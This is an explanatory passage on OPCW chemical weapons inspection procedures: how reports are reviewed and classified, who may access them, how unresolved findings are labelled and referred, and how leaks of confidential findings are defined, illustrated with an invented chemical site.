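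According to Indian guidance from the NACWC, members of the facility review the preliminary findings with officials and receive a copy. The OPCW then sends the final report for comments. In Britain, the National Authority sends the final report to the company, which may comment on it. Unlike the Indian and British procedures, the American rule gives the company a minimum number of days to comment.

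### Reviewing the report of a challenge inspection

The treaty gives governments a better chance to change the text after a challenge inspection, in which one state has accused another of breaking the rules. Paragraphs 59 to 61 of Part X of the Verification Annex in the Chemical Weapons Convention set out a separate procedure:

| | Routine inspection | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Early report | Preliminary findings, given to the inspected state at the plant | Preliminary report, due 72 hours after the team returns to its main workplace |
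| Who receives it | Inspected state | Director-General, then the accusing state, the inspected state and the Executive Council |
| Draft of the final report | The treaty does not require one | Due to the inspected state within 20 days of the inspection |
| What the state may do before the final text | Discuss the preliminary findings and propose changes | Propose changes and identify confidential data that should stay inside the Secretariat |
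| Who decides on changes | The inspectors | The Secretariat |
| Final report reaches the Director-General | Within 30 days, with the state's comments | Within 30 days |

A state that receives the draft on day 20 has up to ten days to discuss it before the final report is due. It can identify information unrelated to chemical weapons that is too confidential to circulate outside the Secretariat. It can also propose changes to the text. The Secretariat must consider these changes and, at its own discretion, adopt them "wherever possible".

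Even an accused state therefore has no veto. But it sees the text again after the inspectors have left the site and had time to think, and the team no longer decides alone. In a routine inspection, by contrast, the company's best chance to have a secret removed lasts less than a day.

The difference probably reflects who will read each report. The final report of a routine inspection goes to the inspected state and the Secretariat. A challenge report goes on to other governments, including the accuser, which may be a rival with its own chemical industry. Details of the accusation go into an appendix that stays inside the Secretariat.

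However, the accusing state and the Executive Council receive the preliminary report well before the inspected state has to receive its draft of the final one. The team must take account of the treaty's confidentiality rules when it writes the preliminary report, but paragraph 60 of Part X gives the inspected state no chance to review it first. If the preliminary report disclosed a secret, other governments would already have it by the time the inspected state reviewed the draft final report.

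Under paragraph 44 of Part X, inspectors also may not seek or document information that clearly has nothing to do with the suspected violation, unless the inspected state expressly asks them to. A government might ask because it wants extra facts on record to clear its name. Inspectors must discard any material that turns out to be irrelevant.

American companies have a weaker guarantee of time to comment after a challenge inspection than after a routine one. The eCFR's *Post-inspection activities* for challenge inspections lets a company comment on the final report but sets no minimum number of days.

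### Would a veto be better?

The trace of a Schedule 1 chemical shows most clearly why inspectors need the final say over which facts stay in the report. If governments could delete facts, one that had broken the treaty would delete the trace. Honest governments would suffer too, because nobody in The Hague could tell whether their clean reports had been edited.

A narrower veto, limited to trade secrets, would have much the same problem. Sample results and process data are often commercially sensitive, but they are also among the best evidence of what a plant has been making. A government could call almost any awkward result a trade secret. Someone would then have to decide whether that claim was true, which would restart the dispute over relevance.

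This arrangement has drawbacks for companies, because the inspectors who wrote a sentence also decide whether it is relevant, and nobody independent is at the plant to hear an appeal. A company also depends on officials who may care more about the declaration than about the company's chemistry. FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a legal article on the treaty's effects on American industry, puts the possible loss of trade secrets first among companies' most notable concerns, ahead of legal liability, trade restrictions and the cost of compliance. That concern was about inspections and declarations in general, so it is not evidence that inspectors have often insisted on including trade secrets in their reports.

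An inspected state can put pressure on inspectors even without a veto. Inspectors work to a tight deadline and rely on the state for a room, transport and records. Governments already influence how much detail the reports contain, and one that argues over every sentence can probably get a less detailed report without having the right to delete anything. The inspectors also have some leverage, because they write the section on how well the state cooperated.

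On balance, the arrangement seems fair for chemical plants. Inspectors can usually state their conclusion without revealing the secret, as they could with the catalyst and the customer list. Where they can't, the secret is likely to be something the OPCW has good reason to know. Companies are most exposed when a team leader insists on including a detail that is only slightly relevant and the 24 hours are running out.

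The OPCW could reduce that risk without giving governments a veto. A Secretariat official outside the team could rule on disputed passages by telephone before anyone signs. The officials who object could describe the problem without naming the catalyst. The Secretariat could also treat the final report it sends out around day 10 as a draft and consider deletions until day 30, much as it must after a challenge inspection. That might add little work if governments suggest amendments as rarely as the British experience implies.

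## How inspection reports are classified and who may read them

The inspected state has limited power over what the inspectors write, but a good deal of power over how the OPCW protects the report, because it can choose the confidentiality level and the inspectors must respect that choice. It has less control over who reads the report, which the OPCW decides separately.

The treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex) sets the basic rules. Information is confidential if the state that supplied it, and to which it refers, designates it as confidential. It is also confidential if the Director-General judges that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage that state or the mechanisms for carrying out the treaty. The Director-General can therefore protect information that a state failed to designate, but can't override a state's designation.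 The OPCW's Confidentiality Policy implements these rules with three levels of classification.

### Three levels, defined by harm

Each level corresponds to the harm that unauthorised disclosure could do to a state, a company, an individual or the Convention itself. The OPCW gives examples of what might belong at each level:

| Level | Harm from unauthorised disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Would be prejudicial | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters between governments and the Secretariat |
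| OPCW Protected | May cause substantial damage | Inspection reports, facility agreements, plans for inspections, unpublished information about production processes |
| OPCW Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage, for instance to national security or commercial secrecy | Samples and their results, process flow diagrams, site photographs, detailed customer lists |

The prefix "OPCW" keeps these levels distinct from any similar markings that governments use at home.

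There is no monetary threshold between substantial and serious damage. Whoever sets the classification level has to consider how much harm disclosure could do and how much it could advantage one company, person or state. The harm and the advantage can differ in size. A leaked account of a safety incident might embarrass a company without helping its competitors, while the name of a catalyst could save a competitor years of research.

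The definitions classify information as Restricted if its disclosure "would" be prejudicial and as Highly Protected if disclosure "would" cause serious damage, but as Protected if disclosure only "may" cause substantial damage. A government unsure how much harm a document could do therefore has some reason to choose Protected.

The examples are only a starting point, because some kinds of information appear under more than one level. Annual declarations appear under all three, since each government decides how sensitive its own declaration is. Process information appears under two. The OPCW lists unpublished information about production processes under Protected, and specific data on processes and their parameters under Highly Protected. The difference seems to be how detailed the information is. An inspection report may well include both the fact that a plant works in batches, which would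 probably be Protected at most, and the temperature and pressure at each step, which could be Highly Protected.

The Secretariat strictly controls even the unclassified information it receives from governments and cannot publish it without their consent, according to a supplement for National Authorities (OPCW, 2008).

### Who sets the level

An inspected state has no right to rewrite the inspection report, but in practice it decides how the report is classified. According to the OPCW, a state has "ultimate authority" over the classification level of the information it provides. OPCW staff write the inspection reports, and for most documents that the Secretariat produces, the author proposes a level and the Director-General makes the final decision. But inspectors draw heavily on what the state and the company show them, and the OPCW requires them to mark a report based on such information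 with the level the state indicates. They must also protect anything they gather during the inspection at the level the state prescribes.

The inspected state can set a classification level during the inspection, with immediate effect. If its wishes are unclear, the inspectors treat the information as Highly Protected until they have consulted the state. This default favours the company, because information that an official forgets to mark gets too much protection rather than too little. It is less convenient for headquarters, so inspectors should encourage the state to choose a level whenever possible.

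A document that uses classified information must also normally be classified at least as high as its most sensitive source. For example, if a Secretariat official evaluates a site using a Restricted declaration and a Protected inspection report, the evaluation must normally be at least Protected. The official must classify it higher if the combination reveals more than either source did alone, as it might if someone could work out a plant's output from its reactors and operating hours. The Director-General has authorised the head of the Office of Confidentiality and Security, which supervises these rules inside the Secretariat, to approve exceptions.

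A cautious government that marks everything Highly Protected gains less than it might expect. A high level does not block any distribution that the Convention requires, and it makes the report more awkward for headquarters to handle, which presumably doesn't help a government that wants the Secretariat to finish with it quickly. Still, nobody at the OPCW may lower the level of a state's information without that state's written consent, and the level lasts indefinitely unless the state gives an end date.

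#### The company's part in the decision

In Britain, the company has to agree to the classification of the preliminary findings before the inspectors finalise them, according to the UK government. This is best understood as a domestic arrangement, which gives the company no formal authority at the OPCW because the organisation accepts information on a state's behalf only from that state's official representatives. Company staff know which details would help a competitor, so officials get their agreement before settling the classification with the inspectors. If the company wanted Highly Protected and the officials insisted on Protected, the inspectors would presumably follow the officials.

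During the negotiations, Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for a workshop in Rome, noted that the draft Confidentiality Annex did not mention proposals from companies. Greco suggested requiring governments to take them into account where necessary. The final annex contains no such requirement, so a company in a country without something like the British practice may have no say.

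The UK government also recommends giving the findings the same level as the site's declaration, but this could leave them with too little protection. A government might reasonably mark a declaration Restricted because it doesn't cover manufacturing processes, whereas the OPCW's own example puts inspection reports at the higher level of Protected. A company should therefore reread the plant descriptions before it agrees to use the declaration's level for the findings.

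### Classifying three facts from the invented site

Suppose the government marked the invented company's declaration Restricted. The inspectors' findings now include the corrected number of plants, a description of one plant's process, and the catalyst's name, which the company tried and failed to have removed. The levels below are inferences from the OPCW's criteria and examples.

The number of plants could be Restricted, like the declaration it corrects. A competitor would learn almost nothing from the number. An account of how the miscount happened might need to be Protected, since the examples for that level include detailed reporting on anomalies at a facility.

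The process description should be classified as Protected. It covers the type of reaction and the main equipment, which the company has never published, but leaves out the operating conditions that would let someone copy the process.

The catalyst's name should be classified as Highly Protected, whether or not it is relevant to the inspection, because its disclosure could do serious commercial damage. If the team leader has insisted that the name is relevant, the state can require this classification. If the inspectors have taken an irrelevant secret to The Hague by mistake, the OPCW must treat it as Highly Protected unless the state specifies otherwise.

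A document must be classified at the level of its most sensitive part, so this one name would make the entire report Highly Protected. Replacing the name with "a solid catalyst" would lower the report's classification to Protected. The officials could argue at the closing meeting that the team leader's colleagues would find the report easier to copy and use without the name.

If the name stays, the inspectors can mark each paragraph with its own classification level or put all the confidential material in an annex. The whole document would still be Highly Protected, but someone could later extract the number of plants without reassessing every page. The form for preliminary findings, which the UK government reprints, already has spaces to enter separate levels for samples, interviews and any records that leave the site.

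### Who may read a report in The Hague

A report's classification level determines how carefully the OPCW must handle it, but not who may read it. Negotiators originally combined the two in a draft that Greco describes as having four categories: information for the public, information for member states, information for the Secretariat alone, and information that inspectors could not take away from the plant. By 1995, the test for confidentiality included the damage disclosure could do and the advantage it could give, according to the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW's *Expert Group on Confidentiality Eighth Report* (1995).

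It makes sense to decide how sensitive a document is separately from who may read it, because a very sensitive document can have many legitimate readers. The treaty requires the Secretariat to provide other member states with declarations, even those that a government has marked Highly Protected. Under the early draft, officials would have had to either put such a declaration in a category for wide distribution or keep it from governments entitled to see it.

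#### Need to know

Inside the Secretariat, staff may read a confidential report only if they need it for their work. The OPCW gives nobody access because of rank alone, and the Director-General decides doubtful cases. At the invented site, an official who checks declarations would need the corrected number of plants. A specialist who reviews the conclusion about Schedule 1 chemicals would need the process description, but someone who books the inspectors' flights would need neither detail.

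Whoever grants access to Protected or Highly Protected information must refer explicitly to the reader's professional duties. Access to Highly Protected information also requires written permission for each case. The Secretariat should record who has had access to confidential information and when. Before anyone copies a Highly Protected document, a senior official other than the person making the copy must normally give approval. The Secretariat numbers each copy.

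#### Notice to the inspected state

Under the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex, the Secretariat must notify a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities there. If a new evaluator were to read the invented site's report on 13 March 2026, the government should have heard about that person by 11 February, possibly before it knew an inspection was coming. The notice therefore covers a person's access to information about the country and need not name a particular report.

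The state receives notice of inspectors when the Secretariat proposes them for the role. The annex requires only notification for other staff and gives the state no veto over them. A government with a specific worry, such as an evaluator's past work for a competitor, could presumably raise it during the 30 days.

#### Codes, laboratories and records at the plant

The Secretariat also has to handle and store information in a form that does not directly identify the facility, as far as effective verification allows, so it uses codes. The cover page of the preliminary findings has spaces for both the site's name and its code, so the code can't hide the site from someone who has that page. The code is more useful in separate files, where officials can use it instead of the name. Even then, an experienced chemist might recognise a site from its products and equipment.

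Laboratories that analyse samples and experts with official tasks may need confidential information even though they work outside the Secretariat. To share it with them, the OPCW requires specific authorisation from the Director-General or a senior delegate, notice to the state concerned and a secrecy agreement. It must give them only the minimum they need. For example, a laboratory testing for Schedule 1 chemicals would be unlikely to need the plant's operating hours.

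When inspectors need photographs, plans or other sensitive papers only to inspect one site, the simplest protection is to keep the papers locked up there. The Secretariat does not classify material that never reaches it, but inspectors must treat these papers as at least Highly Protected while using them. This arrangement resembles the fourth category in the early draft, but it can't protect a secret that an inspector has already copied into the report.

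### What other governments receive

The OPCW's Confidentiality Annex requires the Secretariat to give member states the data they need "to be assured of the continued compliance" of the others. Under paragraph 2(b), this data includes governments' declarations and annual reports, general reports on the results and effectiveness of verification, and anything else the Convention requires the Secretariat to supply to all members.

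Reports on individual inspections are not on the list, so a government doesn't routinely receive the report on a chemical plant in another country or the comments attached to it. Reports that raise a concern, and those from challenge inspections, can be distributed differently.

The treaty does allow wider circulation. Under paragraph 17 of the annex, the Secretariat must, if necessary, put the information in a report "into less sensitive forms" before sending it beyond the Secretariat and the inspected state. The OPCW gives the example of a revised inspection report that omits sensitive material. If another government needs confidential information for a particular purpose, such as clearing up a doubt about compliance, the Director-General or a senior delegate normally has to confirm that need and get the agreement of the state concerned.

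The treaty entitles other governments to request a list of a state's organic chemical sites with basic details of each, and the declaration form in the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2013) uses a symbol to mark the information they will receive. Once the government declares four plants at the invented site, other governments may see the corrected number without seeing the inspection report or learning that inspectors found the mistake. They would not see the process description or the catalyst's name.

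#### How the documents reach them

Governments traditionally exchanged classified documents with the OPCW by diplomatic pouch or in person. Under the OPCW's 2008 procedure, a government's representative made an appointment at headquarters and collected the document in front of two staff members, who checked the representative's OPCW identity card. If the document's title was confidential, the fax announcing its arrival referred to it only as "a document".

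The OPCW now exchanges some of these documents through a secure electronic system. Under the terms in its *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2025), the Secretariat can use the system to send registered governments documents classified up to Highly Protected. The terms list inspection reports as an example but do not specify which governments may receive them. The inspected state is an obvious recipient, so the listing is not evidence that other states receive them too.

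The OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026) gives some idea of what other governments receive. In 2025, the Secretariat used the system to send redacted declarations to 35 states and its classified annual Verification Implementation Report, covering 2024, to two. Other governments may have collected the same documents on paper, so these figures don't show how many read the annual report. By April 2026, 69 states had registered for the system.

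A government that receives classified information must protect it according to its classification level. As a rule, it should protect the information at least as well as comparable material of its own. It must also explain its arrangements to the OPCW on request. Even so, with each additional recipient, more officials see the information and more computers hold it, which is one reason companies would rather keep their process descriptions in The Hague.

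### Release outside the OPCW

The OPCW treats sharing information with its own bodies and member governments differently from releasing it to anyone else. The Director-General may publish general information about how the treaty is working if it contains nothing relating specifically to a member state. Information about a particular state may be published only if it is unclassified and that state has requested or agreed to its publication.

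This allows fairly informative summaries. The OPCW published a summary of its 2018 verification work (OPCW, 2019), and its report on the treaty's implementation in 2024 also covers verification (OPCW, 2025). Readers can learn how the system as a whole is working without learning what an inspector wrote about a given plant.

Suppose the invented government wanted to publish the finding that its site had no Schedule 1 chemical. It could ask the OPCW to declassify that sentence, but releasing it to the public would require a separate decision. The government could authorise the release fairly easily, since the state's consent is the main condition. The rules do not require it to ask the company, although a sensible official would.

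The OPCW may also need to give confidential information to another organisation, for instance when it refers a serious matter to the United Nations. Unless the state concerned has agreed, the Executive Council or the Conference of the States Parties must decide whether to share it. The Director-General must also be satisfied that the recipient can protect the information. The OPCW can attach conditions, such as returning the document after a set period or showing it on a screen at a meeting without handing out copies.

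The policy is unclear about what happens if the state objects. It requires the Director-General to obtain the state's written consent for the proposed release, but prohibits the state from withholding consent to avoid its obligations under the treaty. It doesn't specify who decides whether a state is refusing for that reason, or whether the Executive Council can go ahead with the release anyway. This hardly matters for an ordinary report like the invented one, but it could matter a great deal if the report contained evidence of a violation.

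### The cost of keeping reports closed

Under this secrecy, a government that distrusts its neighbour is allowed to see the neighbour's declarations and the Secretariat's general reports, but not the inspection reports that connect them. It has to trust that the inspectors looked properly, and that someone in The Hague would have noticed if they hadn't.

A summary of inspection results can hide weak work. Every team reported meeting its aims in 2010 and 2011, but some of the reports from those years barely described the chemical processes. A government that knew only the overall results would not have noticed the problem. Others could learn of it because the Secretariat reviewed its own reports and published its findings.

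Member states do get some information about the confidentiality system itself. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024), the Conference receives an annual update on how the Secretariat handles confidential information. The update helps governments judge whether their secrets are safe, but not whether an inspector visited a particular plant.

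Before governments had finished negotiating the treaty, Greco warned about excessive secrecy. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, treated its verification results as confidential and had a good record of protecting them. By 1991, however, it faced growing calls to give the public more detail. Greco concluded that overly strict confidentiality rules could limit the transparency needed to maintain confidence in a treaty.

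The argument for closed reports is that companies and governments would be less willing to cooperate without them. Greco reports that Western chemical industry associations supported the proposed treaty but insisted on adequate protection for business information. The risk of losing confidential information was also one of the main reasons some governments, particularly non-aligned ones, were reluctant to accept compulsory inspections at another state's request. These were negotiating positions, and people who want concessions tend to overstate their fears, so the positions don't prove that companies would have refused to cooperate with a more open system.

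Still, the fear is plausible. The OPCW has more than 190 member states, and many of them have chemical companies. If all these governments could read the plant descriptions, the invented company would have good reason to cover more equipment, volunteer less in its briefing and dispute more of the draft's wording. Other governments would then receive more reports, but each would contain less information. Keeping the readership small probably lets inspectors see more, which matters a lot because they depend so heavily on what company staff explain to them.

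Protecting trade secrets is a strong reason to keep catalysts and reactor temperatures confidential, but a much weaker reason to withhold the result of an inspection. A competitor gains very little from knowing whether the inspectors met their aims or left a question open. The British government could tell Parliament, without revealing anything about anyone's chemical processes, that its 2025 inspections left no unresolved issues.

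The Secretariat could send every member state a short result for each inspected site, identifying the site by its code. The final report already begins with a summary, and paragraph marking would make that summary easier to separate from the rest. The Verification Implementation Report may already contain something similar, but outsiders can't check because it is classified.

If even so short a text circulated more widely, officials might try much harder to keep an open question out of the report, because every other government would read about it. The Secretariat could reduce that pressure by waiting to circulate the text until the state had had a chance to correct minor errors. The government in the invented example could then fix its declaration before other states read the result, and the inspectors would have less trouble recording the fourth plant.

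## How unresolved findings reach the Director-General and the Executive Council

Most inspections end with the OPCW and the National Authority each closing their file. According to the UK government, they do this after the final report has gone to the Director-General, if nobody has comments or anything left to do. An unresolved point can delay closure, and what happens next depends largely on which of three labels the Secretariat gives it.

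### The three labels

The mildest label, "gather further information", means that the inspectors have found a difference between the declaration and the site and recommend that the government correct it in its next declaration. The government doesn't have to do anything before then. Typical examples given by the UK government are a wrong address or owner, the wrong number of plants, and wrong product group codes or production ranges.

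An issue requiring further attention is a more serious mistake or omission. The company may have left out a plant that was doing declarable work, failed to mention a scheduled chemical, or given a very inaccurate production figure. The government has to act, for instance by correcting and resubmitting a declaration, and the company has to supply the new figures.

An uncertainty means the inspectors could not confirm something they came to verify. The company may have lost or withheld records, so the inspectors cannot reconcile what it bought, made and used with what it sold. Or the inspectors may not have seen enough of the site to rule out Schedule 1 chemicals. The UK government says uncertainties are very rare but attract a lot of attention, because they suggest to every member state that the inspected state is breaking the Convention. A British company could also face prosecution under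 section 22 or 25 of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996.

The labels depend on what the inspectors know as well as how badly the company behaved. A company that lost its records in a flood could be left with an "uncertainty" even though it had done nothing sinister. If inspectors found a plant making nerve agent, they would have an established fact, and the treaty has a separate rule for that.

### Which label the fourth plant would get

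The miscount at the invented site would probably get the mildest label, since the number of plants is on the British list of minor differences. Other discoveries in the same building would lead to different results. The outcomes below are inferences from the British guide and the treaty:

| What the inspectors find | Likely label | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Unscheduled organic chemicals already included in the declared total | Gather further information | The government declares four plants next time |
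| Unscheduled organic chemicals missing from the declared total | Gather further information, or an issue requiring further attention if the total is far out | The government corrects the range next time, or resubmits its declaration |
| 250 tonnes a year of an undeclared Schedule 3 chemical | Issue requiring further attention | The government declares the chemical, and the site becomes open to Schedule 3 inspections |
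| A locked door that nobody will open | Uncertainty, if the inspectors cannot rule out Schedule 1 production | The Director-General asks the state for clarification |
| Illegal production of a Schedule 1 chemical | None of the three is adequate | The Director-General informs the Executive Council |

The second case is the hardest to classify. A plant that the company forgot to declare changes the number of plants and perhaps the production range, and the British guide lists both as minor differences. But the guide also gives undeclared plants as an example of an issue requiring further attention. The classification probably depends on the size of the omission. A plant that adds 5 per cent to the site's output is easier to treat as a slip than one that doubles it.

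The treaty defines neither of the two milder labels, so a government that disagrees with the choice of label has no treaty definition to cite. In the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2017* (2018), "gather further information" typically covers declaration problems too small to count as issues requiring further attention, "according to the Secretariat's internal practices".

The choice of label also affects how soon the government must act. Suppose it had already filed its declaration for 2025 when the inspectors arrived in March 2026. If they chose the mildest label, it could wait until early 2027 to declare four plants. If they recorded an issue requiring further attention, it would probably have to amend the 2025 declaration.

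### From the plant to the Director-General

Paragraph 51 of Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex requires inspectors to raise any ambiguity promptly with the state's representative, who must clear it up during the inspection. If inspectors still have a question about an object or building, they can have it photographed to clarify what it is for. The report includes the photograph and the unresolved question, so a picture of a plant that a company keeps locked may still reach the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague.

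The two sides can also agree to extend the inspection. An extra afternoon may give someone time to find the key or fetch records from another office, which is worthwhile if it avoids an uncertainty.

If the question remains unresolved, it becomes a pending issue, which the Secretariat later classifies. Paragraph 64 requires the Director-General to approach the state if either the report contains an uncertainty or the state cooperated poorly. Even if the inspectors confirmed every figure in the declaration, the Director-General would still have to raise the matter with the state if they reported that officials had obstructed them.

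Paragraph 64 does not mention issues requiring further attention. Secretariat staff and the National Authority presumably settle most of them without involving the Director-General personally.

The paragraph sets no deadline for the state's reply. If the invented government had refused to open the fourth plant, the report and the government's comments would reach the Director-General by 2 April 2026. The government might then send the production records or offer the inspectors another visit. If that satisfied the Director-General, paragraph 65 would not require the Executive Council to be told. The OPCW would presumably still count the uncertainty in its published total for the year, without naming the site.

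### Referral to the Executive Council

Under paragraph 65, the Director-General must inform the Executive Council "without delay" if uncertainties "cannot be removed" or the facts suggest a breach.

This requirement is less strict for uncertainties than it sounds, because the Director-General first has to judge that further questions are pointless, and the treaty does not limit how long the questioning may go on. A government that sends a partial answer every few weeks could probably postpone a referral for some time. Evidence of a breach leaves less room for delay, because paragraph 65 does not require the Director-General to seek clarification first. If inspectors confirmed illegal production of a Schedule 1 chemical, the Director-General could go straight to the Council.

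Under Article VIII of the treaty, the Council then consults the state and can ask it to correct the problem within a set time. It can also inform all member states or refer the case to the Conference of the States Parties. In especially grave and urgent cases, it can take the case directly to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council.

The OPCW's dealings with Syria give some idea of how well this process works when a government resists. They concerned a weapons programme and special inspections ordered by the Council, so they are a poor guide to ordinary industry cases. In July 2020, the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and related facilities and to settle the open questions about its original declaration. Syria did none of this in time, according to the OPCW's *Review of the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023).

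In November 2018, inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a Syrian research centre in Barzah. According to the OPCW (2024), they raised it again in December 2023 but received no new technical information that would let the Secretariat close the issue. Separate talks about Syria's declaration stalled from April 2021 to October 2023, mainly because Syria refused a visa to the OPCW team's lead technical expert. The Council can pressure a government and publicize its refusal, but it can't force the government to answer.

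### What an objection achieves at each stage

The state's objection is most useful before the Secretariat chooses a label, because the label is already in the final report when the state receives it for comment. If the team leader hints at the closing meeting that the fourth plant may become an issue requiring further attention, the officials should argue against that label in writing before the inspectors leave. Their argument can go in the section on pending issues or in the comments annex, where the Secretariat will see it while deciding.

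The inspected state's comments on the final report do not remove an uncertainty, so the Director-General still has to approach the state, but the comments can make that exchange much shorter. If the state attaches the missing production records, the Director-General may only need to have someone check them. If it just insists that the inspectors were wrong, the Director-General has nothing new to check and may conclude sooner that the uncertainty cannot be removed.

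Commenting may have a small drawback, because the British guide describes both sides closing their files when nobody has comments or pending actions. A government that objects to the wording of a minor correction might therefore keep open a file that would otherwise have closed within the month. This is a reason to save written comments for points that matter, such as a description that makes a miscount look like concealment.

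Paragraph 65 does not explicitly require the Director-General to pass on the state's comments if the matter goes to the Executive Council. The state can present its position again when the Council consults it.

#### The company's position

The company still has to act through its government. It cannot appeal a label to the Director-General, address the Executive Council or start a formal dispute.

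The company's and the government's interests may differ by then. The British National Authority is also responsible for monitoring compliance with the Chemical Weapons Act, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. If poor company records caused the uncertainty, the government's best defence in The Hague might be to blame the company and show that the government was enforcing the law. Such a company would be wise to get its own legal advice before helping to draft the state's reply.

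### Disputes between governments

Articles IX and XIV of the treaty give governments other ways to pursue a disagreement. Under Article IX, a government that doubts another's compliance can question it directly, and the other government must answer within 10 days. The government with doubts can also send its question through the Executive Council, which must forward it within 24 hours, with the same 10-day limit for the answer. If the answer is inadequate, that government can ask for more information, and the Council can have the Director-General set up a group of experts to examine the evidence. If the doubt remains 60 days after the request to the Council, the government can ask for a special session of the Conference.

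A government can also ask the Council to help clear up doubts about its own compliance, which might suit a state that considers those doubts unfair. But no government had used any of these procedures through the Council by October 2022, according to the OPCW. Governments had instead raised their concerns with one another privately.

Other governments rarely see inspection reports, so their questions are more likely to come from their own information. The U.S. State Department (2024) says the United States reviews other states' compliance independently, using intelligence among other sources. The United States could therefore have doubts about a site that inspectors had cleared or never visited.

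Article XIV covers disputes over what the treaty means or how it applies, including disputes between a state and the OPCW. The parties must try to settle them by negotiation or other peaceful means. They can involve the Council or the Conference and, if both sides agree, the International Court of Justice. A disagreement over whether two connected buildings count as one plant could in theory fall under this article, but a government would be very unlikely to take it to court.

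Member states usually discuss questions that affect many sites in informal consultations. The OPCW held three of these on industry inspections in 2024. Settling a question this way can take years. The treaty's rules for organic chemical sites cover production "by synthesis", and governments have long discussed whether that includes processes using living organisms or enzymes. This was on the agenda in 2017 and again in 2024. An inspector and an official could disagree about such a site in good faith, and neither the Secretariat nor the company could settle the question for everyone else.

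It is harder to tell how often governments dispute findings about individual plants. The OPCW's annual accounts of industry inspections give totals but do not describe disagreements. The inspection report and the government's comments on it are both confidential, so a government could contest a finding for years without the public knowing.

### How often inspectors record each kind of open point

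Inspectors recorded no uncertainties in 2023 or 2024. They recorded issues requiring further attention in about one inspection in 20 and recommended corrections in more than half:

| Year | Industry inspections | Inspections with an issue requiring further attention | Inspections with further information recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 241 | 23 (9.5%) | Not comparable |
| 2018 | 241 | 13 (5.4%) | 180 (75%) |
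| 2023 | 196 | 10 (5.1%) | 116 (59%) |
| 2024 | 200 | 11 (5.5%) | 108 (54%) |

The figures for 2018 come from the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019). For 2017, the OPCW reported 152 separate observations but not how many inspections produced them. It does not seem to have published the 2025 figures yet.

The type of site greatly affects how often inspectors record issues requiring further attention. In 2017 and 2018 together, they did so in 20 of 84 Schedule 2 inspections, or 24 per cent, and in 11 of 338 inspections of organic chemical sites like the invented one, or about 3 per cent. Schedule 2 declarations are more detailed, and inspectors check three years of them instead of one, so there is more room for error.

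Even 3 per cent is well above the single case in 252 inspections at organic chemical sites in 2010 and 2011. Companies may have made worse mistakes in the later years, or the Secretariat may have become more willing to use the label, but the totals don't show which.

In 2024, errors in declarations also led inspectors to visit three organic chemical sites that turned out not to qualify for inspection. A government trying to hide something would be unlikely to draw inspectors to a site they had no reason to visit, so these errors look like ordinary carelessness.

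The OPCW's accounts of industry inspections in 2023 and 2024 do not show how long it took to close the files. The British guide implies about 30 days for a report with nothing outstanding. The files from the 11 inspections in 2024 that required further attention could have taken a few weeks to close, or much longer.

### Why there are so few uncertainties

By October 2022, the OPCW had conducted 2,466 inspections at organic chemical sites and reported no uncertainties from them. One explanation is that the sites were complying. Most companies that make paint ingredients or plastics have no interest in nerve agents, and the corrections that inspectors do record are mostly routine.

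Good escort work is another. The UK government attributes Britain's record largely to its officials' experience and to the companies' preparation and cooperation. An escort who knows which invoice the inspectors need can resolve a possible uncertainty in five minutes. This is a proper use of escorts as long as the invoice is genuine, because the inspectors get their answer.

The more worrying possibility is that inspectors and their supervisors avoid the label. It embarrasses a government that pays part of their budget, and it obliges the Director-General to get involved. The Secretariat chooses the label after the team has gone home, and other governments can't see how it decides. Some evidence also suggests that the Secretariat's standard for a successful inspection has been low. Even the teams behind the thin reports of 2010 and 2011 said they had met their aims, and the OPCW reported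 the same perfect result for 2017 and 2018.

Inspectors have also had little chance to find the evidence that is hardest to explain away, because they rarely take samples. They took and analysed samples at six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024, 11 of 241 in 2015, and none in 2021 or 2022. The OPCW calls sampling an objective and powerful way to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals and wants it to become more routine.

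Discrepancies are common when the OPCW can compare two independent sources. Exporting and importing governments both declare their trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. The OPCW reported that the two sides' declarations for 2023 showed discrepancies in 567 of the 807 transfers large enough to declare, or 70 per cent. The Secretariat follows these up with the governments concerned, and they do not count as uncertainties from inspections. Most are probably clerical, but they make a perfect record at the plants a little more surprising.

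However, inspectors do not generally seem afraid to annoy governments. They recorded an issue requiring further attention at almost a quarter of Schedule 2 inspections in 2017 and 2018, and each one meant extra work for a National Authority. The simplest explanation for the zeros may be that an uncertainty requires a real failure of access or records, which a cooperative government can nearly always prevent. If so, inspectors' reluctance may matter only in a few borderline cases.

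The Secretariat could test this with its own files. It could count how many pending issues team leaders recorded at the plants and how many of those became milder or disappeared in the final reports, then check whether new evidence had arrived in between. If supervisors often dropped issues without new evidence, that would suggest reluctance.

Even if a report of zero unresolved findings is honest, it covers only the sites that inspectors visit. In 2024, they visited 137 of the 4,441 organic chemical sites open to inspection, or about 3 per cent. At that rate, they would need about 32 years to visit each site once. These routine inspections would also never reach plant sites that governments had failed to declare.

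## What happens when confidential findings leak

A company can pass an inspection with no open points and still suffer if a competitor obtains the report. The Director-General can investigate the leak and punish OPCW staff, and governments can prosecute. But the OPCW does not have to pay for the damage, and an investigation cannot restore a trade secret once it has leaked.

Suppose the report on the invented site still named the catalyst, so the government marked the report Highly Protected. In September 2026, a foreign competitor publishes a patent application that names the catalyst and describes the process in almost the same words as the inspectors did.

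### Breaches and violations

The OPCW's Confidentiality Policy defines a breach of confidentiality as any unauthorised disclosure of OPCW information to a person, government or private body, regardless of the discloser's intentions or the consequences. A violation happens when someone ignores the rules for handling confidential information and so creates a clear risk of unauthorised disclosure, even if no disclosure follows.

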